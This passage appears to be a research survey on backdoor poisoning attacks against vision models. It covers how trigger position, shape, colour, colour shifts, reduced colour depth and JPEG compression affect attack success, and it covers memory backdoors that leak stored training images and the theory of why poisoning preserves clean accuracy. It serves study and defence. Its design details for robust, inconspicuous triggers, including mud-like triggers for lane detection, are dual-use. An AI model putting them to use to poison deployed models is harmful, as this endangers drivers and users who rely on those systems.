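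The way Li and colleagues prepared the data probably made the static trigger especially sensitive. They shifted the training photographs at random by up to four pixels, as is usual for CIFAR-10, but stamped the trigger on afterwards, so its position never varied during training. An attacker who poisons a stored dataset can't control this order, because the victim's program would shift the photograph and the trigger together.

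Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3-pixel trigger and tested the trigger at all 900 possible positions. The ASR was high only at the exact training position. Averaged over all positions, it was around 10%, no better than chance with ten classes. They also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with 3-by-3 and 9-by-9-pixel triggers in the top-left corner. Both triggers stopped working when moved a short distance from the corner.

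### Why position matters to a convolutional network

This sensitivity is surprising at first, because a convolutional layer treats all positions alike. It slides a small filter $w$, often 3 by 3 weights, over the image $x$ and computes the same weighted sum everywhere:

$$(w * x)_{i,j} = \sum_{a,b} w_{a,b}\, x_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

If a pattern moves two pixels to the left, a convolutional layer's response to it also moves two pixels to the left. A network made only of such layers would respond to a trigger the same way anywhere in an image without borders. Real networks differ from this in several ways.

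Padding is one reason a trigger's position matters. At the edge of an image, part of the filter lies outside, and most networks fill the missing pixels with zeros. For example, a filter might add up three neighbouring pixels in a row, and a trigger might be three pixels with the value 9. If the trigger is at the right-hand edge, the response at its last pixel is 9 + 9 + 0 = 18. If the trigger is further in, on a background with the value 5, it is 9 + 9 + 5 = 23. A trigger in a corner has padding on two sides, so a network can learn the trigger and the edge together as one feature. That feature no longer matches if the trigger moves two pixels inwards, even though the trigger itself is unchanged.

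Pooling, which shrinks the image between layers by merging neighbouring values, also makes position matter. Suppose a layer averages pixels in pairs. The row 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, 0, 0 becomes 0, 4.5, 9, 0. If the three 9s move one pixel to the right, the result is 0, 0, 9, 4.5, with the two non-zero values in the opposite order. If they move two pixels, it is 0, 0, 4.5, 9, which is the original response shifted by one place. A small trigger can therefore give later layers different values depending on how it lines up with the pooling grid. Networks usually shrink the image several times, and each time fewer shifts of the trigger keep the same pattern of values.

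Many networks end with fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position in their input, so training on a response in the bottom-right corner does not adjust the weights for the same response in the top-left. This can't fully explain the sensitivity to trigger position. Standard ResNets average the last set of responses over all positions before the final layer, yet Li and colleagues found ResNet-34 no less sensitive than VGG-19.

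Training with a static trigger also doesn't push the network to ignore position. A network that responds to the pattern anywhere has the same loss on the poisoned images as one that responds to it only in the corner. The network that responds only in the corner may even do better on clean images, because some of them contain similar small patterns elsewhere. Neither Li and colleagues nor Abad and colleagues tested these causes separately, but Abad and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks sometimes use a feature's absolute position.

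Salem and colleagues showed that a trigger's position alone can determine which class a network outputs. They gave each class its own part of the image and trained networks to output that class whenever a square of random pixels appeared there. The squares for all the classes came from the same random distribution, so only their position indicated the class. The networks gave the intended class on approximately 100% of triggered images. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy on clean images was 92%, compared with 92.4% without a backdoor.

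### Triggers that move during training

The right-hand column of the table above shows how much of the sensitivity comes from training with a static trigger. When Li and colleagues varied the trigger in training, mirroring and shrinking no longer reduced the ASR. Shrinking leaves black borders, which a network could learn as the trigger if only poisoned images had them, so the researchers transformed the clean training images as well.

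The tolerance doesn't extend far beyond the variation in the training data. The varied triggers in this experiment came from images shrunk by up to four pixels, and the ASR fell sharply when the test images were shrunk further. A defender who transforms images more strongly than the attacker expected can still stop the backdoor, but loses more clean accuracy.

In their simplest attack, Salem and colleagues drew a new square of random pixels for each poisoned image and put it in one of four places. The ASR was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of face photographs, even though the test images had newly drawn patterns. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than two percentage points. The networks presumably learned something that all the squares share, such as their noisy texture, since they cannot have memorised particular pixels.

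With the pattern generator, 8 and 16 positions worked as well as 4. But when Salem and colleagues allowed every position in the image, both the ASR and clean accuracy dropped significantly. A trigger might still work at every position, because the network here had to tell the patterns for different classes apart, which is much harder than recognising one pattern that always leads to the same class.

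They also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on transformed images. Mirroring reduced the ASR to 93.4% for the random squares, compared with about 1% for Li and colleagues' static trigger. A mirrored square of random pixels is still a square of random pixels, and it may land at or near another position used in training. Random shifts of up to four pixels reduced the ASR to 89.2%. For the generated patterns, which had to indicate a class, mirroring reduced the ASR to 88.6% and shifts reduced it to 73.2%.

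Varying the trigger can require more poisoned images. In Salem and colleagues' MNIST experiment with generated patterns, the attack needed 30% of the training data to be poisoned to work perfectly when they trained the generator and classifier together, but about 10% was enough when they trained the generator beforehand. Li and colleagues saw the same problem in an attack that poisoned only a quarter of the images in one class. Varying the trigger lowered the ASR on unaltered test images from 95.6% to 86.0% on VGG-19, which they attribute to the small number of poisoned images.

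### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, converts each into a list of numbers using the same weights, and compares all the patches with one another in a step called self-attention. An image of 224 by 224 pixels typically gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network also receives information about where each patch was, so it can still learn to respond to position.

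Ordinary triggers work on vision transformers. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) found them at least as vulnerable as convolutional networks. BadNets squares succeeded slightly more often on transformers, and single-pixel triggers had similar success on both. Those tests do not show what happens when the trigger's position changes.

In the *PASTA* experiments, Liu and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with a trigger that filled one patch in the centre, and tested the trigger in each of the 196 patches. The average ASR was 99.30% when the trigger replaced the original pixels. It was 79.76% when they added a faint trigger to the original pixels, and this trigger was much less effective in the four corners. A faint trigger trained in the top-left corner worked well only in its own row and column of patches. They also trained transformers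 with the faint trigger in either of two patches. Over three such pairs, this raised the average ASR by about ten percentage points, but the average was only 68.82% when the pair was two opposite corners.

Liu and colleagues conclude that backdoors in transformers spread to other positions because of self-attention, but in their own comparison of attacks, some triggers worked almost anywhere in the image and others rarely worked away from their training position. A BadNets patch of the same size had an ASR of 99.93% on ImageNet at its training position, but an average of only 1.17% over all positions. On three smaller datasets, the average was between 11% and 15%. Trigger strength explains only some of this variation. Strengthening one central trigger raised the average from 67.01% to 98.89%, but two other attacks that altered ImageNet images by similar amounts had averages of 99.83% and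 2.33%.

The comparison with convolutional networks is also uneven. Liu and colleagues moved the trigger one pixel at a time in the convolutional networks but by whole patches in the transformers, so in the transformers it always filled exactly one patch. A three-pixel shift, which disables many static triggers in convolutional networks, would split the trigger between two or more patches in a transformer, but they did not test this.

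*TrojViT* (2022) appears to claim the opposite, that position matters little in convolutional networks and a great deal in transformers. It argues that convolutional networks extract local information, so triggers in different positions should be similarly successful. This is reasonable when the position is chosen before training, and Abad and colleagues found the four corners about equally effective on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the trigger moves after training, however, the measurements by Li and colleagues and in *PASTA* contradict it.

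### Shape

Most of these experiments used square triggers, so they provide less evidence about shape. Abad and colleagues left shape, among other properties, for later work. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the attack improves significantly when the attacker chooses the trigger's shape and location based on which parts of an image a network relies on. Because both change together, the result does not show how much of the improvement comes from shape.

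Li and colleagues also tested an attack with a trigger whose shape is symmetrical, so mirroring leaves it unchanged. On VGG-19, the attack's ASR was 95.6% on unaltered images and 95.7% on mirrored ones. Shrinking the images by four pixels, which does move the trigger, reduced the ASR to 3.7%.

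## The colours of the trigger

A trigger's colour set contains the colours its pixels may take. A colour space is a coordinate system for describing colours. Some papers call the colour set "the colour space of the trigger", so readers have to check which meaning is intended. A colour set can be written in any colour space, but some of its properties are easier to see in one than in another.

### Brown in two colour spaces

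Vision models normally receive images in RGB. A common alternative is HSV, which stands for hue, saturation and value. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation measures how far a colour is from grey, and value is the largest of the three RGB numbers as a share of 255. If $M$ is the largest RGB number and $m$ the smallest, then

$$V = \frac{M}{255}, \qquad S = \frac{M-m}{M}, \qquad H = 60^\circ \cdot \frac{G-B}{M-m}$$

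where the formula for $H$ applies to colours in which red is largest and blue smallest. The dark brown (101, 67, 33) has $V = 101/255 \approx 0.40$, $S = 68/101 \approx 0.67$ and $H = 60^\circ \cdot 34/68 = 30^\circ$.

Now suppose that the light drops by half and all three RGB numbers halve with it, to (50.5, 33.5, 16.5). The value falls to 0.20, but hue and saturation stay the same because the factor of one half cancels in both fractions. In RGB, the colour has moved by

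$$\sqrt{50.5^2 + 33.5^2 + 16.5^2} \approx 63$$

The dull purple (101, 67, 96) is also 63 units from the original brown, so purple paint and the same mud in the shade are equally far from the original in RGB distance.

A backdoor that needed exact RGB values would fail if the lighting changed, while one that depended on hue and saturation could still work. A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum of RGB values, so halving them halves the sum. A network can learn to compare the colour channels, which is roughly how hue is calculated, but training on one exact colour doesn't require this.

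Real lighting changes pixel values in more complicated ways. Most cameras store brightness on a curve, so halving the light reduces each number to about 73% of its original value, and automatic exposure may brighten the picture again. A low sun or a street lamp also changes the hue by adding its own colour. Rounding alone can change the hue of very dark pixels. At 4% of its original brightness, the brown becomes (4, 3, 1), with a hue of 40°. Brown also depends on value, since the original brown's hue and saturation at full value give (255, 169, 83), a light orange.

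### Choosing a colour before training

Abad and colleagues compared black, white and green squares as triggers. They picked the green, (102, 179, 92), at random to avoid the extremes of the scale. Black squares in the corners of MNIST images had a low attack success rate (ASR) because those corners are already black, so a poisoned image is an ordinary digit with a false label. White squares worked in the same corners.

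The results on colour photographs are harder to explain. In the middle of CIFAR-10 images, small green squares worked, while small black and white ones mostly failed. In the corners, GoogLeNet learned white squares much more easily than black ones. With the smallest square and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the ASR was almost 90% for white in the bottom-left corner and 10% for black in the top-right. These two triggers differ in position as well as colour, but Abad and colleagues report a similar gap with both colours in the top-right. On TinyImageNet, green did best in the middle, and only large green squares reached an ASR of 40% in a corner.

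The frozen layers could be part of the reason. Shadows and highlights are common in photographs, so the existing filters may have separated a flat green square from its surroundings more easily than a dark or bright one. Abad and colleagues did not test this and conclude only that the best colour depends on the dataset and the model.

Colour made less difference in an experiment on object detectors. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) normally used a blue square as the trigger, but they also trained two detectors, FCOS and DINO, with four other squares. The images showed traffic signs. One attack was meant to make the detector misclassify a sign, and the other to make it miss the sign. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

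| Trigger | Wrong class, FCOS | Wrong class, DINO | Missing sign, FCOS | Missing sign, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 93.13 | 90.43 | 83.68 | 92.31 |
| Green | 98.22 | 97.33 | 96.27 | 99.35 |
| Red | 97.15 | 96.44 | 93.04 | 97.57 |
| Yellow | 97.51 | 95.38 | 96.27 | 95.49 |
| Multi-coloured | 97.15 | 93.39 | 93.36 | 95.95 |

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that the trigger's appearance has minimal impact, and every colour they tested worked. However, blue came last in all four columns of results, up to 13 percentage points behind the best colour, while green came first or tied for first in all four. Even red and yellow, which they included because these colours can blend into traffic signs, beat blue.

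The multi-coloured square lowered DINO's clean accuracy in the wrong-class attack. DINO scored 49.34 on the standard measure for detectors, compared with 53.46 with the blue square. Dunnett and colleagues suspect that a complex pattern is hard to make out in such small triggers, which were at most 24 pixels wide. However, the plain red square lowered DINO's score just as much in the missing-sign attack, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

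The two sets of results are compatible because the training was so different. Abad and colleagues poisoned at most 2% of the images and kept most filters frozen. Dunnett and colleagues poisoned 50% and added a penalty to the loss whenever the detector still confidently recognised a triggered object. Trained this way, a detector can learn a colour that a mostly frozen classifier would miss. But no amount of training could make the black square work on MNIST, because it leaves the image unchanged. All five squares in the detector experiment changed the image.

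### Changing the colour after training

Li and colleagues also tested changing the trigger's colour after training. Their 3-by-3 trigger had only two pixel values, 0 (black) and 128 (mid-grey). In the test images, they kept the trigger's black pixels and changed its grey ones to other values between 0 and 255. The ASR fell sharply as the grey became darker, but brightening it, even to white, made no difference.

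A simple filter can behave in this asymmetric way. Suppose a filter subtracts the value of a black trigger pixel from that of the grey pixel beside it, and a result above 100 activates the backdoor. The original trigger gives 128 − 0 = 128, which is enough. Replacing the grey pixel with white gives 255, which is also enough, but replacing it with a dark grey of 64 gives only 64. Training imposes no upper limit on the contrast unless clean images contain similar patterns with higher contrast. Li and colleagues did not examine the filters, but this explanation would fit earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Barni and colleagues, in which a trigger worked better when it was stronger than in training.

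The curve does not directly predict the effect of a shadow, because Li and colleagues changed only some of the trigger's pixels, whereas a shadow also darkens the surroundings. Grey also has no hue, so the experiment doesn't test changing a trigger from one hue to another.

Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, tested a change of hue on a video world model, which predicts the next frames of a driving video from the previous ones. Their trigger was an object, an oncoming delivery rider dressed in yellow, and the backdoored model was meant to predict the road without the rider. They edited the rider into 5% of the training clips. The control test used a rider in blue who matched the yellow one in scene, position, size and movement.

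| What the model saw | Share of clips in which it vanished from the prediction |
|---|---|
| Yellow rider, model without a backdoor | 18.8% |
| Yellow rider, backdoored model | 92.5% |
| Blue rider, backdoored model | 34.2% |
| Yellow bicycle, backdoored model | 39.9% |

Changing only the rider's colour removed most of the effect, and so did changing only the object while keeping it yellow. The model therefore seems to have learned the combination of colour and object. Shuai and colleagues describe the backdoor as specific to its trigger, but the backdoored model still lost a blue rider in about a third of the clips. Some of those failures are unrelated to the backdoor, since even the model without one lost the yellow rider in 18.8% of clips. It is unclear how often that model would have lost the blue rider.

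In the training clips, Shuai and colleagues matched the rider's appearance to the scene, with strong highlights in sunshine, softer colours under cloud and a darker jacket at night, so the brightness of the yellow varied while its hue stayed roughly the same. A model trained this way could plausibly tolerate a change of light and still distinguish yellow from blue, much as a classifier tolerates changes in a trigger's position if that position varied during training. Confirming this would require success rates for each kind of lighting.

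### One exact colour or many shades

RGB has $256^3$, or about 16.8 million, colours. A static trigger of one colour uses only one of them, while BadLANE uses every brown in its collection of mud pictures. For illustration, a hypothetical set of every colour within 20 units of (101, 67, 33) in each channel would have $41^3 = 68{,}921$ colours, or 0.4% of the total.

When each poisoned image uses different shades from such a set, a network can't rely on any single shade. Zhang and colleagues tested their backdoored detectors with ten mud pictures not used in training. These also activated the backdoor, in some cases slightly more reliably than the patterns drawn from the colour set.

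Brown triggers outperformed white ones even when the trigger was neither moving nor irregular. Zhang and colleagues trained some detectors with a static brown patch and others with a white patch of the same size. Averaged over simulated sunlight, shadow, rain and snow, the brown patch's ASR was 3 to 18 percentage points higher, depending on the detector. They did not compare one shade of brown with many with everything else kept the same, so the benefit of using many shades by itself remains unknown.

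The drawback for the attacker is that ordinary brown objects, such as a dirt verge or a van, might activate the backdoor. A trigger of one exact colour carries far less of this risk, because a photograph is extremely unlikely to contain a 30-by-30 square of exactly (101, 67, 33).

BadLANE's small loss of clean accuracy doesn't rule out accidental activation. If 28 of the lane dataset's 2,782 test images contained enough brown to activate the backdoor, and the detector got every lane in them wrong, clean accuracy would fall by only about one percentage point. A direct test would need images with brown objects but no mud trigger.

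The closest thing to such a test is an experiment with a small robot car on an indoor track. With a clean lens and no mud stickers on the track, the backdoored car still left its lane in 1 of 20 runs (5%) in normal indoor light and 2 of 20 (10%) in bright light. Zhang and colleagues did not report the same runs with a detector that had no backdoor, so these may have been ordinary steering errors.

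An attacker can reduce accidental activation by making the trigger depend on more than colour. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses a pair of traffic cones, which are common on roads, as the trigger. The backdoor is meant to respond only when the cones have the right shape and position. However, such a trigger is less robust to changes in the camera's view.

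### Shifting every colour

Some triggers have no shape or location at all. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Color Backdoor*, added the same small colour shift $t$ to every pixel $p$ of an image:

$$p' = p + t = (p_1 + t_1,\ p_2 + t_2,\ p_3 + t_3)$$

The three numbers can be coordinates in any colour space, and the choice changes the trigger's effect. In RGB, a shift of (10, −5, 15) turns the brown (101, 67, 33) into (111, 62, 48) and the grey (128, 128, 128) into (138, 123, 143), a faint purple. In HSV, a shift of 10° in hue alone turns the brown into (101, 78, 33) but leaves the grey unchanged, because grey has no hue.

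Jiang and colleagues searched for colour shifts that a network would learn easily and that would keep the picture looking natural. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, these shifts had an ASR of 97.55%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.05% to 89.77%. Random shifts had an ASR of 92.02% on CIFAR-10 and 83.54% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, so a network can learn a colour shift fairly easily even when nobody has optimised it.

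Many developers randomly change the colours of training images to make a model less sensitive to colour. Jiang and colleagues tested shifts in six colour spaces while varying hue and saturation by up to 30% during training. On CIFAR-10, the ASR ranged from 81.62% for a shift in HSV to 96.80% for one in XYZ, a colour space based on measurements of human vision. HSV also had the lowest ASR on CIFAR-100. This may be because the random changes directly affected two of the three HSV coordinates. But the shifts also differed in size and direction, which may explain part of the gap.

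Across 50 trials, adding a random colour shift to every test image sometimes reduced the attack success rate (ASR) a lot and sometimes hardly at all. It helped only when the random shift was in the opposite direction to the trigger. For example, a shift of (−10, 5, −15) cancels a trigger of (10, −5, 15) and restores the original colours.

### JPEG compression

Most photographs are stored as JPEG files, which discard some information. JPEG separates brightness from colour, divides the image into small blocks, and describes each block by its average and a series of increasingly fine patterns. It stores the fine patterns least accurately, so compression blurs the sharp edges that a small patch depends on. Compression largely preserves a uniform colour shift because the shift changes the average of every block.

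Jiang and colleagues compressed CIFAR-10 test images at a JPEG quality of 75 and gave them to models trained on uncompressed images.

| Trigger | ASR before compression | ASR after compression |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform colour shift | 97.55% | 96.89% |
| BadNets patch | 99.98% | 41.56% |
| Picture blended over the image | 96.03% | 16.72% |
| Slight warp | 96.14% | 13.05% |
| Photographic filter | 99.14% | 23.16% |

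The colour shift survived compression almost unchanged. A filter like those in photo apps (last row) also changes colours across the whole image, but it lost most of its effect, so changing the whole image may not fully explain why the shift survived. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to their search for an effective shift. They did not test this by reporting how a randomly chosen shift fares after compression.

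Compression weakened the patch, but the patch still worked on two images in five. Compression also lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points for both the BadNets model and the colour-shift model. This loss could be smaller on full-size photographs, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and a standard JPEG block of 8 by 8 pixels covers a sixteenth of the picture.

### Fewer colours

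Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, used a reduced colour depth as the trigger. An ordinary image has 8 bits per channel, or 256 levels. Reducing it to $d$ bits leaves $2^d$ levels, and every value moves to the nearest one:

$$T(x) = \frac{255}{2^d - 1} \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{x\,(2^d - 1)}{255}\right)$$

The default was $d = 5$, or 32 levels. The brown (101, 67, 33) becomes (99, 66, 33), and rounding changes each channel of any colour by at most about 4. The method also used dithering, which spreads each pixel's rounding error over its neighbours to prevent visible bands.

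This trigger's colour set has $32^3 = 32{,}768$ colours, all of which also occur in ordinary photographs, so no single pixel can reveal the trigger. The network has to look across many pixels to detect that all the colours in between are missing.

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.91%, and clean accuracy was 94.54%, compared with 94.88% without a backdoor. The attack still worked well with 6 bits per channel but weakened at 7, where rounding changes each value by at most 1. Wang and colleagues asked 40 people to pick out the triggered traffic signs after explaining how each attack worked. The participants were wrong about 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 5% for images with a patch.

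Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process, and they used a special training method, so these figures do not apply to an attacker who can only poison data. They suggest that checking colour depth could expose the trigger. JPEG compression might damage it, since decompressing the image can fill in the missing levels, but their main experiments do not include compression. Harmless images with a limited palette, such as old computer graphics, could resemble triggered ones.

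### A different pattern in each channel

A trigger can also carry separate information in each of the three colour channels. In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024) trained models to store some of their training images and return them in response to a trigger. Squares in the green channel give the class of the stored image, squares in the red channel give its number within that class, and a pattern in the blue channel gives the part of the image to return. Overlapping red and green squares look yellow, but the yellow has no separate meaning.

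The backdoored model outputs a piece of a stored image instead of a wrong label. A classifier with 100 classes produces 100 numbers, enough for a 10-by-10 patch of one colour channel, and an attacker can rebuild the image by requesting one patch after another. On CIFAR-100, a vision transformer stored 5,000 images this way. The rebuilt images had an average similarity of 0.915 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. Clean accuracy fell from 71.4% to 62.2%, a far greater loss than in most backdoor experiments, and a customer could easily notice it.

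Luzon and colleagues also tried a less conspicuous trigger, with the address encoded in the top rows of an ordinary picture using one channel and one pixel per mark. It worked moderately well on the vision transformer, with a similarity of 0.592 for 5,000 images. On VGG, a convolutional network, the similarity was only 0.202 for 200 images. They attribute the lower similarity to convolutional layers having difficulty detecting single-pixel marks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's single-pixel trigger did work on a convolutional network, but that network did not have to read a whole row of marks correctly.

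## How training stores the trigger and keeps clean accuracy

A backdoored network has to label a photograph of a cat "cat" and label the same photograph "truck" when the trigger, which may be a single pixel, is added. Ordinary training can produce such a network because the two tasks need not require conflicting changes to the same weights.

### The two-part loss

In their comparison of trigger designs, Abad and colleagues write the loss on a poisoned training set as a sum over $n$ clean examples and a sum over $m$ poisoned ones:

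$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \left[\, \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} L(f_\theta(x'_j), y_t) \right]$$

Here $x'_j$ is an image with the trigger and $y_t$ is the attacker's label. Training reduces the total of the two sums without distinguishing between them.

Suppose 49,500 images are clean and 500 have the trigger and the label "truck". Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the label. A network that ignores the trigger might give "truck" a probability of 0.001 on the poisoned images. Its loss would be 6.9 on each, or about 3,450 in total. If its average loss on clean images is 0.05, the clean images contribute 2,475, so 1% of the images would cause more than half of the total loss. Raising the probability of "truck" to 0.99 on the poisoned images would reduce their total loss to about 5.

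To fit the 500 "truck" labels, a network can more easily respond to the trigger than memorise each photograph, because one feature accounts for all the labels. It could also answer "truck" more often in general, but that would increase the loss on clean images.

### The last layer

Yu and colleagues describe how this works in a classifier's last layer. The earlier layers turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called features. The last layer gives each class $i$ a score $w_i \cdot \phi(x) + b_i$, where the weights $w_i$ and the bias $b_i$ come from training. If the trigger changes the features by $\delta$, the attacker's class $t$ beats another class $j$ by a margin $\Delta$ when

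$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot\phi(x) \;+\; (w_t - w_j)\cdot\delta \;+\; (b_t - b_j) \;\ge\; \Delta$$

A network might have a feature that is 0 on every clean image and 1 on every triggered one. Without the trigger, a photograph of a cat scores 8 for "cat" and 1 for "truck". If training gives the feature a weight of 12 for "truck", the triggered photograph scores 13 for "truck" and 8 for "cat", so the network answers "truck". On clean images the weight is multiplied by 0, so the scores don't change.

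Training tends to find such a weight because the trigger is consistent. Each poisoned image changes $w_t$ in proportion to $(1 - p_t)(\phi(x_j) + \delta)$, where $p_t$ is the current probability of the attacker's class. The $\phi(x_j)$ part varies with the picture, and clean images of cats and ships push the "truck" weights in the opposite direction. The $\delta$ part is the same each time in this idealised case, and no clean image opposes it. As $p_t$ approaches 1, the changes shrink, so the weight grows little once the backdoor works.

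All this requires a feature that responds to the trigger, either one the network already has or one that training builds in the earlier layers.

### Clean accuracy

In the example above, a network with a weight of 12 on the trigger feature and one with a weight of 0 give identical outputs on every image without the trigger, so testing on clean images cannot distinguish them, however many images are used.

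In practice, poisoning usually lowers clean accuracy slightly. The table shows the average clean accuracy that Abad and colleagues measured with no poisoned training images and with 2% of them poisoned.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 98.50% → 98.31% | 85.17% → 84.40% | 21.73% → 20.89% |
| GoogLeNet | 98.75% → 98.58% | 92.54% → 92.18% | 70.07% → 69.79% |
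| ResNet-152 | 98.83% → 98.19% | 96.88% → 96.56% | 83.96% → 81.90% |
| VGG-19 | 99.09% → 99.30% | 93.02% → 92.77% | 72.66% → 72.33% |

Only ResNet on TinyImageNet lost more than one percentage point of clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues suggest that even a small change to the training data affects how well such an accurate network generalises.

These averages include triggers that failed, so they don't exactly measure the accuracy lost to a working backdoor. When a network can't detect the trigger, the poisoned images are just mislabelled photographs, which can reduce accuracy by themselves. Most triggers in the corners failed on TinyImageNet, so mislabelling may explain part of ResNet's drop in accuracy. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the corner triggers also failed on GoogLeNet, which lost only 0.28 points.

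### When the two goals conflict

The goals conflict if clean images already contain the trigger pattern. Suppose 500 poisoned images have the pattern and the label "truck", and 4,500 clean images of other things also have the pattern. Only 10% of the images with the pattern are then labelled "truck", so a network that relied on the pattern alone would minimise its loss by giving "truck" a probability of 10%. With five such clean images instead of 4,500, the probability would be 99%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the example of white pixels, which don't work as a trigger in Arctic photographs.

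A high poisoning rate also causes conflict, because clean examples make up less of the training loss. Abad and colleagues replaced clean images with poisoned ones, so their networks had fewer correct examples to learn from. ResNet's accuracy on TinyImageNet fell from 82.90% with 0.5% of the images poisoned to 82.45% with 1%, 82.09% with 1.5% and 81.90% with 2%. About half of the total drop from the accuracy without poisoning had already occurred at the lowest rate.

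The network's capacity, roughly how many different patterns its weights can store, may also matter. VGG had the most neurons of the four networks and usually had the highest attack success rate (ASR), especially on CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues conclude that larger networks are more vulnerable. But AlexNet resisted backdoors the most, even though its final layers are very similar to VGG's. The researchers suspect that AlexNet's dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training, made it more resistant, but they are not certain.

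### Two tasks with one output

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat a backdoor as a case of multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks at once. Such a model usually has shared layers and a separate output layer for each task. But a backdoored model has one output layer for both the main task and the backdoor, so the backdoor can only use labels the main task already has.

On a triggered photograph of a cat, the main task calls for "cat" and the backdoor task for "truck". No output satisfies both. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov combine the losses of the two tasks, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_{m^*}$, using two weights:

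$$\ell = \alpha_0\, \ell_m + \alpha_1\, \ell_{m^*}$$

If the weights on the clean and backdoor losses are badly chosen, the model fails to learn one of the tasks. In ordinary data poisoning, the poisoning rate $\rho$ sets these weights, because the average loss over the training set is $1-\rho$ times the average on clean images plus $\rho$ times the average on poisoned ones.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested how the balance between tasks affected their two-digit number reader with its sum and product backdoors. Its clean accuracy was 95.76% without a backdoor and 94.48% when the three tasks had equal, fixed weights. When an algorithm adjusted the weights during training, clean accuracy rose to 96.04% and both backdoors also worked better. The network could therefore learn all three tasks without losing clean accuracy, and the earlier drop came from the equal, fixed weights. On ImageNet, a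 network trained from scratch had a clean accuracy of 65.3% with or without a nine-pixel trigger.

### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask which learning problems allow a backdoor. They assume two roughly balanced classes and a set $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers, one of which, $h^*$, is always right. They also assume that training picks a classifier from $\mathcal{H}$ with the fewest errors on the training data. The trigger must not change an image's true class.

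Their central concept is memorization capacity. It is the largest number $k$ of separate sets of unusual inputs, $X_1, \dots, X_k$, that a classifier can label in any way at all without changing its answers on ordinary data. For every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, there must be a classifier $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ with

$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

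where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary data. Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack exists if this capacity is at least 1 for sets of triggered inputs. If it is 0, no attack meets their conditions.

A linear classifier can have spare capacity to store a trigger. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and chooses a class by the sign of the sum. In MNIST the corner pixel is always 0, so its weight does not affect clean images. If clean sums lie between −5 and 5, a weight of −10 on the corner pixel leaves them unchanged but makes the sum negative whenever that pixel is 1. In general, if images have $d$ pixels but vary in only $s$ independent directions, the memorization capacity is at least $d - s$. But a linear classifier has no spare capacity if the clean data fill a solid convex region and triggered images must also lie in it, because any change to the boundary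 relabels some clean data.

The number of poisoned examples that is enough for an attack grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/p_{\text{fail}})}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ is a standard measure of how flexible the classifiers are, $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered images on which the backdoor may fail, and $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The number of clean examples doesn't appear, so the poisoning rate can fall towards zero as the clean dataset grows. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) studies the extreme case of a single poisoned example.

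The assumptions fit MNIST better than photographs, because the corner pixels of CIFAR-10 images vary and no classifier labels all of those images correctly. The theorem about zero capacity rules out only backdoors that leave clean accuracy unchanged. It does not cover a backdoor that lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, like many of those in the table.

### How much poison and how strong a trigger

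Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, allow for small errors. They call an attack successful if

$$\max\{r^{\text{cl}}(\hat f^{\text{poi}}),\ r^{\text{bd}}(\hat f^{\text{poi}})\} \lesssim r^{\text{cl}}(\hat f^{\text{cl}})$$

Here $r^{\text{cl}}$ is the average error on clean data and $r^{\text{bd}}$ is the average error on triggered data, where the attacker's label counts as correct. As the training set grows, both errors of the poisoned model $\hat f^{\text{poi}}$ must stay at most a constant multiple of the clean model's error on clean data.

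Their trigger adds the same vector $\eta$ to every poisoned input. If the error is the absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities, and the trigger is long enough, their upper bounds simplify to

$$r^{\text{cl}} \le \frac{r^{\text{poi}} + h}{1-\rho}, \qquad r^{\text{bd}} \le \frac{r^{\text{poi}} + h}{\rho}$$

The term $r^{\text{poi}}$ is the error on the same mixture of clean and triggered data as in training. The term $h$ measures how often clean data lie at least a quarter of the trigger's length away from their class average in the trigger's direction. It is small when clean data rarely resemble triggered data.

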